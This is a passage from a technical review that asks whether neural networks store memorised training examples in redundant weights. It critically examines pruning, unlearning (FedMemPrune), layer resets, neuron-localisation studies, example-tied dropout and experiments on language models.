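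Hooker and colleagues also tried quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits but removes none. One 8-bit version had an accuracy of 76.10% and affected 2,193 images, the same number as pruning half the weights, which gave an accuracy of 75.87%. Even 16-bit rounding, which left accuracy almost unchanged at 76.65%, affected 2,019 images, so part of the count is probably chance disagreement between groups of networks. Pruning 90% of the weights affected 5,136 images, far more than any kind of rounding, but it also reduced accuracy much more. When the loss of accuracy was similar, pruning and rounding affected about as many images, though not necessarily the same ones.

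### Sorting weights during training

In *Robust Early-Learning*, Xia and colleagues (2021) applied the idea of spare weights to training sets with wrong labels. Building on the lottery ticket hypothesis, they argue that only some weights, the "critical parameters", are important for fitting correct labels, while the others tend to fit wrong ones and don't help with new data. Their method re-sorts the weights into these two groups at every training step. According to *Memorization in deep learning*, the critical weights then get the normal gradient update, and the others only shrink towards zero. Xia and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on both artificial and natural label errors.

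The improvement is only indirect evidence about where a network stores wrong labels. Networks tend to fit wrong labels late in training, so slowing that stage could help regardless of which weights the method holds back. A weight can also be classed as critical at one step and not at the next, so the method doesn't identify a fixed set of weights to reset after training.

*Tackling Noisy Labels with Network Parameter Additive Decomposition* (2024), a later paper on label errors, treats every weight as the sum of two numbers instead of sorting weights by importance. One number is for what the network learns from clean data, and the other absorbs part of the effect of wrong labels. For example, a weight of 0.7 might be the sum of 0.5 and 0.2, and resetting it would erase both parts. The paper argues that separating the parts brings the clean one closer to the best solution for clean data than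 stopping training early does. Methods that sort weights and methods that split them both claim to limit the harm from wrong labels, so success at that task can't show whether memorised errors have their own weights or share them with the rest of what the network learned.

Ramkumar, Arani and Zonooz (2023), in *Learn, Unlearn and Relearn*, reset weights to improve learning. They trained classifiers on data that arrived in large batches. After each batch, they used a fifth of it to estimate how sensitive the loss was to each weight. They kept the most important weights, gave the rest new random values and continued training. With CIFAR-100 split into eight batches, this method reached a final test accuracy of 69.60%. A network that kept training without resets reached 62.96%, and one that started from scratch with each batch reached 64.53%. Always resetting the later layers, regardless of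 the data, gave 67.04%.

Ramkumar and colleagues credit the gain to forgetting undesirable information, but their main measures were test accuracy and the gap in performance between training and new data. These don't show which training images the network forgot. Wei and colleagues used almost the same procedure to delete data, and they did measure accuracy on memorised images.

### FedMemPrune

In the federated set-up of Wei and colleagues, each of the ten clients trains a copy of the network on its own images in every round, and a server averages the copies. One client then leaves and asks the others to remove the influence of its data. Its images are no longer available, so the remaining clients have to choose which weights to change without seeing what the network should forget. The method, called FedMemPrune, has three stages:

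1. The nine remaining clients compute the gradient of the loss for each weight on their own images. The server averages these gradients and selects the weights with the smallest averages.
2. The server resets the selected weights to new random values.
3. The nine clients fine-tune the network for another 20 to 40 rounds, depending on the dataset.

The user has to choose what share of the weights to reset. Wei and colleagues found that most gradients were between about $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-6}$, and rose sharply among the top few per cent. They suggest resetting the weights whose gradients are below about $10^{-6}$. This threshold resets about the same share of weights as in their main experiments for CIFAR-10, and a somewhat smaller share, around 70%, for CIFAR-100.

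The rival methods were worst at forgetting memorised images without losing general ability. This table gives percentage accuracies on CIFAR-100 when the clients held different mixtures of classes. The forget set is the departing client's data, and the last row gives the range for all six rivals.

| Method | Most memorised 5% of forget set | Least memorised 80% | Whole forget set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
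| Retrained without the client | 21.74 | 65.28 | 61.30 | 63.89 |
| FedMemPrune | 27.25 | 63.44 | 60.37 | 62.99 |
| FedOSD (a rival) | 56.09 | 62.30 | 61.53 | 59.59 |
| All six rivals | 42.90–56.09 | 57.43–64.74 | 56.75–64.08 | 46.68–61.92 |

Of the unlearning methods, FedMemPrune came by far the closest to the retrained networks on the most memorised images, and it had the best test accuracy. The comparison with FedOSD shows why it helps to group images by memorisation score. On the whole forget set, FedOSD was within 0.23 points of the retrained networks, closer than FedMemPrune. But it still classified 56.09% of the most memorised images correctly, more than twice as many as a network that had never seen them.

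FedMemPrune did not lead in every comparison. On EMNIST, with data shared evenly, another method, NoT, came closer to the retrained networks on the most memorised images, classifying 48.50% correctly compared with 47.39% for the retrained networks and 53.06% for FedMemPrune. But NoT did much worse on the next most memorised 5%, with 75.33% compared with 98.22% for the retrained networks and 94.33% for FedMemPrune.

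The retrained networks' accuracy figures for the most memorised images are probably too low. Wei and colleagues score each image by how well three retrained networks classify it, and they appear to use the same three networks as the baseline. Suppose the original network gets an image right, and a retrained network gets it right half the time. All three retrained networks will miss it one time in eight. The image then enters the most memorised group and counts as a failure for the baseline, although a fourth retrained network would still have an even chance of getting it right. The true target for CIFAR-100 may therefore be somewhat above 21.74%, which would put both FedMemPrune and its rivals closer to it.

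### How much does the reset contribute?

Wei and colleagues varied the share of weights they reset on CIFAR-10, again with different mixtures of classes. They fine-tuned all the networks in this table, including the one with no reset.

| Weights reset | Accuracy on most memorised 5% | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.60% | 77.37% |
| 20% | 43.30% | 77.06% |
| 40% | 25.55% | 75.36% |
| 60% | 18.22% | 73.47% |
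| 80% | 19.00% | 74.24% |
| Retrained baseline | 15.89% | 74.93% |

Fine-tuning alone left most of the images still memorised. Resetting 40% of the weights made the classifier forget most of them, in about half the time retraining took. Resetting 60% or more brought little further benefit and took about as long as retraining. With 60% of the weights reset, accuracy on the whole forget set fell to 78.72%, below the retrained networks' 80.41%.

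The 20% row is the best evidence here that a reset followed by fine-tuning can remove memorised content with little loss of test accuracy. Compared with fine-tuning alone, resetting a fifth of the weights halved accuracy on the most memorised images and lowered test accuracy by only 0.31 points. The result doesn't show that the reset weights stored the memorised content.

Resetting weights also changes the effect of fine-tuning. A trained network already classifies nearly all its training images correctly, so the gradients are small and further training barely changes it. The reset introduces many new errors, so fine-tuning moves the network to a different solution. Fine-tuning uses only the nine remaining clients' images, so the network isn't trained to relearn the tenth client's unusual ones. Resetting a random fifth of the weights might have the same effect.

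Wei and colleagues' own comparison supports this. On CIFAR-10 with evenly shared data, they instead reset weights important to the forget set, choosing them in four ways. After fine-tuning, accuracy on the most memorised 5% was between 15.20% and 26.80%, compared with 20.93% for their own choice of weights. They call the results "relatively similar", but argue that their selection better balances forgetting too much against forgetting too little.

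Wei and colleagues also measured the loss along a straight line from the original network's weights to those of a retrained one. The loss rose sharply after even a small step and fell only near the retrained network. They conclude that unlearning is closer to partial retraining than to a small correction. If so, much of the forgetting after a large reset probably comes from the retraining, whichever weights the reset changed.

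### The one test without fine-tuning

Wei and colleagues measured the effect of a reset before fine-tuning only once, on CIFAR-10 with evenly shared data. They reset about 5% of the weights, either those most important to the forget set or those least important to the retained set. The table gives the network's accuracy on the forget set after each reset.

| Memorisation score | Important weights reset | Redundant weights reset |
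|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 19.00% | 29.60% |
| Next 10% | 24.60% | 42.00% |
| Next 10% | 23.60% | 42.20% |
| Next 10% | 24.80% | 49.60% |
| Bottom 60% | 28.52% | 52.37% |

Resetting important weights badly hurt performance on every group of images, which fits the idea that those weights hold shared knowledge. Resetting redundant weights hurt performance on the most memorised images much more than on the least memorised ones. Wei and colleagues take these results as support for their hypothesis.

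But the second set of weights wasn't redundant, because resetting it seriously damaged the network's general ability. In the same setting, networks retrained without the client classified the least memorised 80% of the client's images with about 99% accuracy, so those images hardly require memorisation. Yet resetting one weight in twenty cut accuracy on the least memorised 60% to 52.37%.

There are two likely reasons. First, the method chooses weights by their gradients, which can be close to zero even for a vital weight. Second, random replacement values can do harm that zeros would not. If a weight has shrunk almost to zero during training, setting it to zero changes little, but a new value of the usual starting size adds noise to every signal that passes through it.

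The table also shows that accuracy on memorised images was 29.60% after resetting redundant weights and 19.00% after resetting important weights. This is a problem for the claim that most memorised content is stored in redundant weights, since one would then expect resetting those weights to do more damage. Wei and colleagues' explanation is that recognising a memorised image depends on shared knowledge as well as the image's own details, so losing the shared knowledge also lowers accuracy. That is plausible, but it means the size of the damage to memorised images can't show where their details are stored. The useful comparison is between memorised and ordinary images under the same reset.

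In percentage points, this comparison favours Wei and colleagues. The difference between the top and bottom groups was 22.8 points after the redundant weights were reset and 9.5 points after the important ones were. However, guessing among ten classes already gives about 10%. Once the bottom group had fallen to 28.52%, the top group couldn't be another 22.8 points lower without doing worse than guessing. One way to correct for this is to subtract 10 points from each figure and ask what fraction of the bottom group's remaining accuracy the top group kept:

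$$\frac{29.60-10}{52.37-10}=0.46 \quad\text{(redundant)},\qquad \frac{19.00-10}{28.52-10}=0.49 \quad\text{(important)}.$$

By this measure, the two resets were almost equally selective. Another common measure is the odds of a correct answer, which is the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The bottom group's odds were 2.6 times the top group's after the redundant reset and 1.7 times after the important one, which still favours the claim. This is weak evidence because the result depends so much on the choice of measure, especially since the table doesn't show how much the figures vary between runs.

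The table also lacks a control in which a random 5% of the weights are reset. Both resets hurt performance on memorised images more than on ordinary ones, so a random reset might do the same. Without that control, we can't tell whether redundant weights have any special connection with memorised images.

Wei and colleagues are fairly cautious. They call their analysis qualitative and note that storage need not be exclusive. In the main text, they claim only that memorised information is "more concentrated in parameters that are less important to the remaining data". This claim is weaker than "primarily stored", the phrase they use in the appendix, but supporting it still requires a comparison with weights chosen at random.

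### Fragile examples

A rival explanation for these results is that memorised images are fragile. A classifier gives each label a score and chooses the label with the highest score. The margin is the difference between the right label's score and the highest score for a wrong label. If memorised images have small margins, even a little damage anywhere in the network will cause it to misclassify many of them.

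A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the damage shifts every image's margin by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. An image with margin $m$ then becomes wrong with probability $\Phi(-m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Give the memorised images a margin of 1 and the ordinary ones a margin of 4:

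| Damage $\sigma$ | Memorised images lost | Ordinary images lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 40.1% | 15.9% |

The damage in this model is exactly the same for both kinds of image, but someone who saw only the second row might conclude that the damaged weights were mainly for storing memorised images.

Evidence that memorised images have small margins comes from studies that retrain a network without some of its training images and check which of those images it then gets wrong. Yoo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *PeriUn*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, removed 3,000 random images from the data and retrained. The original networks classified nearly all their training images correctly, while the retrained ones were right on 92.55% of the removed images. The images that only the original networks got right were mostly those they had been least confident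 about, and these tended to lie near the boundary between two classes. On high-confidence images, the original and retrained networks mostly agreed.

Yoo and colleagues then gave only the low-confidence images in the forget set to an existing unlearning method. On CIFAR-100, this brought accuracy on the whole forget set to 76.22%, compared with 76.15% for retrained networks and 73.20% when they gave the method the whole set. Low confidence seems to help identify which images need forgetting. The paper begins by describing memorised information as "diffusely encoded", the opposite of what Wei and colleagues argue, but its experiments measure the networks' outputs and don't test where the information is stored.

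Networks also forget some images during ordinary training, when nobody removes any weights. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted how often a network started misclassifying each training image after getting it right. This happened often for some images and never for others, and the division into forgettable and unforgettable images carried over across network architectures. Toneva and colleagues didn't measure memorisation scores, so forgettable images may not be the same as memorised ones. But if networks with quite different structures easily forget the same image, the cause probably lies more in the image than in where a particular network stores it.

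The table of reset shares shows a similar pattern in Wei and colleagues' results. Fine-tuning with no reset lowered accuracy on the most memorised 5% of images to 86.60%, while accuracy on the least memorised 80% stayed at 98.50%. Memorised images were affected more even though fine-tuning can change any weight.

They also report a result that seems to contradict the fragility explanation. When each client held very different classes from the others, fine-tuning alone left 92.79% accuracy on the most memorised images and only 52.44% on the least memorised. They conclude that memorised information is harder to forget and sits in weights that fine-tuning rarely changes. But an image can have a low memorisation score either because all the networks classify it correctly or because none do. The retrained networks classified 39.04% of the least memorised images correctly and 48.39% of the most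 memorised. If the original network had classified all the images correctly, the retrained networks would normally have done better on the least memorised group. The original network therefore probably misclassified many of the least memorised images before fine-tuning, so their low accuracy afterwards needn't mean that it forgot them.

The fragility explanation also has a gap. Yoo and colleagues show that a network's predictions for low-confidence images change when it trains without them, but not that these predictions change first when the network loses weights. The fragility and location explanations could also both be true, since memorised images might have small margins and also depend more than other images on a particular set of weights.

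### What would separate fragility from location?

The simplest control is to reset randomly chosen weights and test the network before fine-tuning. Each layer should lose as many random weights as it lost redundant ones, because damage to early and late layers may have different effects. The two resets must also do the same overall harm. If resetting a random 5% did less damage than resetting the redundant 5%, the experimenter could reset more random weights until both networks were equally accurate on ordinary images.

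Suppose a random reset also lowered accuracy on ordinary images to 52%. If accuracy on the most memorised images fell to about 30%, as it did with redundant weights, choosing redundant weights would have made no difference, and the fragility of memorised images would be enough to explain the result. If it fell only to 45%, choosing redundant weights would account for another 15 points of forgetting, which would be evidence that memorised information is stored in those weights.

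Another way to test this would be to pair each memorised image with an ordinary one that the original network classified correctly by the same margin. If the network still misclassified more of the memorised images after a reset of redundant weights, small margins couldn't be the whole reason. This matters because the claim is about particular weights, while a margin depends on the entire network.

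Stronger evidence would be a set of weights whose removal reduced accuracy on ordinary images more than on memorised ones. The fragility explanation predicts that memorised images fail first whatever the damage, so it could not easily account for that result. Neither of Wei and colleagues' resets produced this pattern. Tests on single neurons are more likely to find it, because they do less damage to the rest of the network.

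The same control is needed after fine-tuning, to show whether FedMemPrune's results depend on which weights it resets. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because the pruned diffusion model copied slightly less after losing random heads than after losing the least important ones. To test this in a classifier, someone could reset a random 20% of the weights and fine-tune for the same number of rounds. If accuracy on the most memorised images again fell to around 43% with almost no loss of test accuracy, the method would still be useful for deleting data, but its success would no longer be evidence that memorised images depend on redundant weights.

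## Is a memorised example held by a few neurons or layers?

Experiments that target single layers or a few neurons can help show whether a memorised example depends on a particular part of the network or is merely fragile.

A memorised example is localised if a small part of the network accounts for it. Being localised is different from being stored in redundant parameters. An example could be localised in a neuron that is also needed for the general task, so removing the neuron would erase the example and badly damage the network's performance on much else. An example could also be spread so thinly over thousands of redundant neurons that removing any few of them would have no effect.

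### Replacing one layer at a time

Earlier work, including a 2021 study by Baldock and colleagues, had concluded that image classifiers memorise in their last few layers. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, tested this on CIFAR-10 and two digit-image datasets. They gave 10% of the training images a random wrong label and trained three kinds of network until the networks had learned nearly all the labels, right and wrong.

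They first compared the gradients from mislabelled and clean images in each layer. The mislabelled 10% contributed about as much in total as the other 90%, so each mislabelled image contributed roughly ten times as much as a clean one. This fits the prediction that odd examples become the main source of change once a network has learned the shared patterns. It also weakens the argument that a single example's gradient is too diluted to affect important weights. No layer received an unusually large share of its gradient from the mislabelled images.

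While the network was learning the wrong labels, the gradients from the mislabelled and correctly labelled examples pointed in largely opposite directions in every layer. Maini and colleagues conclude that learning the wrong labels works against learning the right ones. But some of this opposition is automatic, because the two gradients have to cancel at any minimum of the total loss.

Gradients show which layers change during training, but not which of those changes the network needs. To find out, the team took a trained network and reset one layer's weights to their values from earlier in training. Before the 30th pass through the data, the network had learned fewer than 20% of the wrong labels. Yet when the team reset a single layer to a point before then, the network generally still gave the wrong labels it had memorised by the end of training. Resetting the final layers made little difference.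 The layers that did matter varied between kinds of network, but were much the same for mislabelled and clean images.

In a stricter test, they reset one layer to its starting values, froze the others and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, the network again gave the memorised wrong labels to nearly 100% of the mislabelled images, although the layer had not been retrained on them. The frozen layers must still have contained enough information to identify those images and their labels. Most single layers are therefore redundant for memorisation, in the sense that one can be retrained without the memorised examples and the network will still recall them.

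The result is harder to interpret when retraining a layer fails to restore the wrong labels, because the layer may have held them or retraining may have found a different solution. In one MNIST network, accuracy on the mislabelled digits rose above 70% partway through retraining and then ended below 10%, so the other layers had much of the information despite the low final accuracy.

Resetting a single layer is not a reliable way to make a classifier forget. Here, resetting weights and then training on the data to be kept brought back the memorised images. FedMemPrune uses the same two steps and relies on memorised images not coming back. The results probably differ because FedMemPrune resets weights throughout the network and then trains all of them.

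Maini and colleagues repeated the layer experiments with memorised images that were unusual but correctly labelled. The results were similar. Whichever layer they retrained on typical images alone, the network still classified the unusual ones with 100% accuracy.

### Searching for the fewest neurons

Maini and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal would change the network's answer for one training image. In convolutional layers, which scan an image for patterns, they removed whole channels, which they also call neurons. At each step, they used gradients to find the neuron whose removal should raise the loss on that image the most, compared with the average loss on the training data. They set that neuron's output to zero and repeated the process until the answer changed. They averaged the network's output over five slightly noisy copies of the image so that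 the search would not exploit quirks of the exact pixels.

Changing a CIFAR-10 network's prediction required removing 5.1 neurons on average for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a clean one. More than 90% of the mislabelled images required removing fewer than ten. The removed neurons were distributed similarly across the layers for both groups. Accuracy on the other training images was about 10 percentage points higher after removing neurons for mislabelled images than after removing them for clean images.

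These results fit the idea that memorised images depend on a few neurons that other images don't need, but the search was designed to find such neurons. Its score subtracts the average loss, so it is biased against any neuron that matters to many images. This bias applies equally to clean and mislabelled images, so comparing them is still informative. The 10-point difference in accuracy is less informative, because removing 16 neurons would normally do more harm than removing five, wherever they were.

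The fragility explanation would also predict a lower count for mislabelled images, because the correct label is probably a close second to the memorised wrong one. The count could therefore differ even if both kinds of image depended on equally many neurons. The count measures how many neurons must be altered to change the answer, which may be far fewer than contribute to it.

Maini and colleagues also used the count to detect mislabelled images. It ranked a mislabelled image above a clean one 89% of the time, compared with 93% for an earlier method based on how quickly a network forgets an image after training on that image stops. The earlier method does not measure individual neurons, so most of what the count detects could be fragility.

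### Example-tied dropout

Memorised examples can be localised more completely if the training procedure forces them to be. Ordinary dropout switches off random neurons during training. Maini and colleagues devised a version, example-tied dropout, that ties some neurons to particular examples:

1. A fixed share of the neurons in each layer stays on for every image. These are the generalisation neurons.
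2. Each training image gets its own small selection of the remaining neurons, called memorisation neurons.
3. When the network trains on an image, only the generalisation neurons and that image's memorisation neurons are on.
4. After training, all the memorisation neurons are switched off.

A pattern shared by many images helps most if the network learns it in the neurons that are always on. A detail of one image can go into that image's own neurons, where it interferes less with other images. The table shows accuracy before and after the memorisation neurons are switched off. For mislabelled images, accuracy is how often the network gives the wrong label it was trained on.

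| Dataset | Clean training images | Mislabelled training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% → 90.8% | 99.3% → 3.1% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 99.2% | 100% → 0.1% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.9% → 95.8% | 99.6% → 1.4% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

For CIFAR-10, 3.1% is close to the lowest figure one could expect. The network misclassifies 17.3% of test images afterwards. If it misclassified the mislabelled images at the same rate and spread those errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would give the memorised label about 1.9% of the time by chance.

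Maini and colleagues also trained one network with ordinary dropout and another with only 40% of the weights, but both still learned over 99% of the wrong labels. They also varied the share of generalisation neurons, which all images use. When each image's selection contained a fifth of the neurons, raising that share from 10% to 60% increased accuracy on clean training images after the switch-off from 86.9% to 95.0%. It also increased the share of wrong labels the network still gave from 2.8% to 6.9%, because slightly more memorised content ended up in the shared neurons.

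Most of the clean CIFAR-10 images that the network forgot were ambiguous, unusual or wrongly labelled in the original dataset. Example-tied dropout thus removes useful memorised examples along with the harmful ones. It shows only that a network can separate memorised content from general knowledge when the training procedure assigns places to each, and a network trained in the usual way may not separate them.

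### A clean separation in modular addition

Among networks trained without setting aside parts for memorisation, the clearest separation between memorisation and generalisation comes from a small arithmetic problem. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97, so that 60 + 50 gives 13. They trained on half of the 9,409 possible pairs, after replacing 35% of the training answers (about 1,650) with random ones. A network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons learned nearly all the corrupted answers and still got nearly 100% of the unseen pairs right.

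Researchers already knew how such a network can solve the problem. Remainders go round in a circle, like the hours on a clock, so waves are a natural way to represent them. Each neuron takes in a wave that depends on the first number, $m$, and a wave of the same frequency that depends on the second, $n$. It adds the two and squares the result, which produces a wave that depends on $m+n$. With enough neurons, the unwanted by-products of squaring cancel out, and the network's score for a possible answer $q$ is approximately

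$$f_q(m,n)\approx\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{97}\,\sigma_k\,(m+n-q)\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons and $\sigma_k$ is the frequency of neuron $k$. For the correct answer, every cosine equals 1, so the score is 1. For any other answer, the cosines have different signs and nearly cancel.

A neuron that applies the rule should therefore have weights that rise and fall in a regular wave. Doshi and colleagues measured this with the inverse participation ratio. They used a Fourier transform to split each neuron's weights into waves of different frequencies, with strengths $\tilde u_j$, and computed

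$$\mathrm{IPR}=\frac{\sum_j|\tilde u_j|^4}{\left(\sum_j|\tilde u_j|^2\right)^2}.$$

The ratio is 1 if all the strength is at one frequency and 1/97, or about 0.01, if it is spread evenly over all 97. The trained network's neurons fell into two groups, one with high ratios and one with low ratios.

The team then removed neurons one at a time, in two opposite orders. When they started with the least periodic neurons, accuracy fell steadily on the corrupted pairs but stayed high on unseen pairs and correctly labelled training pairs. When they started with the most periodic neurons, accuracy stayed high only on the corrupted pairs.

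Fragility can't easily explain the second result, in which the network lost its ability to add but could still recall the wrong answers. Doshi and colleagues also sorted the neurons by the shape of their weights, not by their effect on any example, so their selection method didn't build in the result, as the search for the fewest neurons partly did. In this network, memorised answers depend on neurons that the network doesn't need for addition.

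But modular addition may make separation unusually easy. The rule has an exact solution with a recognisable form, and the corrupted answers are unrelated to it, so learning to add doesn't help a network memorise them. A mislabelled or unusual photograph can share features with ordinary ones. The arithmetic problem also has no rare but correct examples that a network could memorise to help it with others. For photographs, nobody has a formula that shows in advance which neurons a network will use to generalise.

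Even in this problem, the separation depends on how the network is trained. With enough weight decay (a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights), almost all the non-periodic neurons disappeared, and the network gave the correct sum for pairs it had been trained to get wrong. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output, left the non-periodic neurons in place but weakened their signals. Doshi and colleagues found that weight decay had a similar effect in deeper networks and in small transformers (the type of network behind most language models). They acknowledge that their work is limited to problems with known solutions.

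### Spare weights with nothing in them

Spare weights don't necessarily hold memorised content. In *Mnemonist*, Shahin Shamsabadi, Hayes and colleagues (2023) looked for weights that contain no trace of a particular training image. They imagined an attacker who knows the whole training set except one image and tries to reconstruct that image from the trained weights. The attacker trains 40,000 similar networks, each with a different known image in place of the missing one, then trains another network to turn weights back into images.

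This worked much less well on networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their total input is negative. In the first layer, the gradient for the weights $w$ leading into a neuron is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\,R'(h)\,x,$$

where $x$ is the image, $h$ the neuron's total input, $a$ its output and $R'$ the slope of the function that turns $h$ into $a$. The update therefore adds a scaled copy of the image to the weights. But for a ReLU neuron, the slope is zero when $h$ is negative, so an inactive neuron receives nothing from that image. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues call its incoming weights redundant. With sigmoid neurons, whose slope is never exactly zero, almost every group of first-layer weights received a copy of almost every image tested.

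To find the informative weights without watching training, they reset groups of weights to their starting values and measured how much worse the reconstructions became. Ignoring the groups that didn't help reduced the reconstruction error in all four reported runs, for example from 0.204 to 0.174 in one and from 0.091 to 0.073 in another.

This sense of "redundant" differs from the one in Wei and colleagues' claim. A neuron that is inactive for one image may be essential for others, and Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues measured reconstruction rather than accuracy on the general task. However, both senses apply to a ReLU neuron that is inactive on every training image. Removing it doesn't change the network's outputs on those images, and its weights hold nothing from them because they never received a gradient. Such neurons show that not every redundant weight holds memorised content. They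 don't contradict the claim that memorised content sits mostly in redundant weights, because other redundant weights could still hold it.

The results for sigmoid neurons are a bigger problem for localisation. If one image leaves a copy in nearly all the first-layer weights, removing the few neurons that affect its label may leave enough in the other weights to reconstruct the image. These results come from very small networks, with ten neurons per layer, trained for 40 steps.

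### Finding memorised passages in language models

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested five methods for finding the neurons responsible for a memorised passage. They considered only neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately between the attention layers.

In their first test, they chose in advance where a new sentence would be stored. They picked 0.1% or 1% of the neurons at random and trained only the weights leading out of them until the model had memorised a sentence about something that became known in 2021, after the model's training data ended. They then tested whether each method could find those neurons. The best method, Hard Concrete, comes from research on pruning. It fits an on/off switch to every neuron to find a small set that is enough to recall the sentence. In Pythia-6.9B,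 a model with 6.9 billion weights, the sentence was stored using 0.1% of the neurons. Hard Concrete found 46.4% of these when it selected the same number of neurons, and 82.3% when it selected five times as many. Random guessing would find 0.1% and 0.5%.

The second test used passages that models had memorised during ordinary training. Given the first 32 tokens, the models could predict almost all of the next 48. Chang and colleagues removed the neurons that a method identified for one passage and measured the effect on that passage, on other memorised passages and on ordinary text. The table gives the results for the Hard Concrete method.

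| Model | Neurons removed per layer | Accuracy lost on the passage | Accuracy lost on other memorised passages | Rise in perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 0.1% | 34.6 points | 2.4 points | 0.03 |
| GPT-2-XL | 0.5% | 57.1 points | 4.8 points | 0.11 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.1% | 29.2 points | 3.8 points | 0.16 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.5% | 57.7 points | 14.7 points | 0.52 |

Removing a random 0.5% of neurons lowered accuracy by at most half a point. The other memorised passages make a better control than ordinary text, because the models had memorised them just as well. If the removals had only damaged a fragile ability to recite, recall of those passages should have fallen about as much as recall of the target. So this is good evidence that a memorised passage depends on some neurons more than on others.

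It also gives some support to the claim about redundant parameters. Hard Concrete selects neurons using only the target passage and doesn't deliberately avoid those that matter for other text, yet perplexity on ordinary text rose only slightly. However, there is no comparison with passages the model hasn't memorised. If removing the neurons most important to an ordinary paragraph had just as little effect on other text, the result wouldn't be specific to memorised passages.

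However, the passages are held by more than a few neurons. GPT-2-XL still predicted about two fifths of the tokens correctly after the removal of 0.5% of the neurons in each layer, or about 1,500 in total, though any competent model would probably guess some of those tokens. Using another method, Chang and colleagues compared removing about 300 neurons spread across the layers with removing the same number from a single layer. Spreading the removals damaged the passage more than removing neurons from any single layer except the first one they tried, and removals from that layer also badly damaged other memorised passages.

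Related passages seem to share neurons too. Removing the neurons for one postal address also damaged the model's recall of other addresses, and the same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues can't tell whether this happened because their methods were imprecise or because the model stores related passages together.

Attention heads, as well as feed-forward neurons, may be involved in memorisation. An analysis of memorised paragraphs in another language model singled out one attention head in an early layer, whose activity correlated strongly with rare tokens.

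### What later experiments change

Some passages that a model can recite may not be stored in any particular neurons or layers. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) sorts recited text by the attention patterns it produces, and finds that the model can predict a significant share of it from general language ability. A search for the neurons behind such a passage would find neurons that support this general ability, and removing them should make the model worse at other text.

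Even truly memorised text can be hard to separate from a model's general abilities if it reads like normal language. In a controlled experiment, *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) found that memorising natural-looking sequences became entangled with general language abilities, which made the sequences hard to remove afterwards. One would expect such text to be harder to separate than the random answers in the arithmetic problem. The paper proposes giving each repeated sequence its own neurons during training, much as example-tied dropout does for images.

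The first test by Chang and colleagues was also artificial in that the model learned only one sentence. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) made the test more realistic by continuing to train two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of a pool containing most of the model's weights. Training on a person's details could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while training on ordinary text could change all the weights.

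The team then used three unlearning methods to try to remove the details of people in three of the groups, and checked which weights the methods changed. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from those groups shows more sign of having been targeted than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. A method that changed weights indiscriminately would score 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of the three methods, SimNPO, scored 0.515. A fourth method, which was given the location of the details and could change only those weights, scored 0.915.

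SimNPO still suppressed the email addresses almost as well as the method that was given the location of the right weights. A model can therefore stop giving memorised answers even when the changes mostly miss the weights where training stored them. This undermines the common argument that if changing some weights makes a model forget information, those weights must have held it. Boglioni and colleagues cite earlier work by Hase and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, which similarly found that the success of editing or unlearning did not depend on targeting the weights that localisation methods identified.

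Boglioni and colleagues also stored personal details in weights they chose at random, and the models' scores on most general tests barely changed. A language model can evidently memorise such details without using its least important weights. But training forced the details into the chosen weights, so the experiment can't show where they would have gone otherwise.

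## Is memorised content separated by direction in weight space rather than by weight?

The experiments described so far mostly remove or reset individual weights, neurons or layers. A network could also store memorised content in directions that combine several weights, which would separate it from general knowledge without reserving any weights for it.

### Two weights that both look critical

Suppose a network's output is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, where each input is either +1 or −1. The two inputs are equal in 99% of the training examples and opposite in the other 1%. With a squared-error loss, each entry of the Fisher matrix is the average product of two inputs, so the matrix is

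$$F=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.98\\0.98&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal gives the curvature for changing one weight at a time. Both entries are 1, so the two weights appear equally critical when each is scored separately by curvature. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the directions with the highest and lowest curvature, and the eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. The curvature is 1.98 when both weights change by equal amounts in the same direction, and 0.02 when they change by equal amounts in opposite directions.

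Say that training ends with weights of 3 and 1. The network then outputs 4 for an ordinary example whose inputs are both +1, and 2 for an odd example whose inputs are +1 and −1. If these are the answers it was meant to learn, three possible edits have the following effects:

| Edit | Weights | Ordinary output | Odd output | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Set first weight to zero | 0, 1 | 1 | −1 | 4.5 |
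| Set second weight to zero | 3, 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Remove the difference | 2, 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.02 |

The weights 3 and 1 are the sum of a shared part (2 and 2) and a difference (1 and −1). Removing the difference leaves both weights at 2 and changes the output only for odd examples. One of the network's two directions is therefore redundant, although neither weight is. If real networks store memorised content this way, the claim about redundant parameters could be true for directions but false for single weights.

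### Ranking directions with K-FAC

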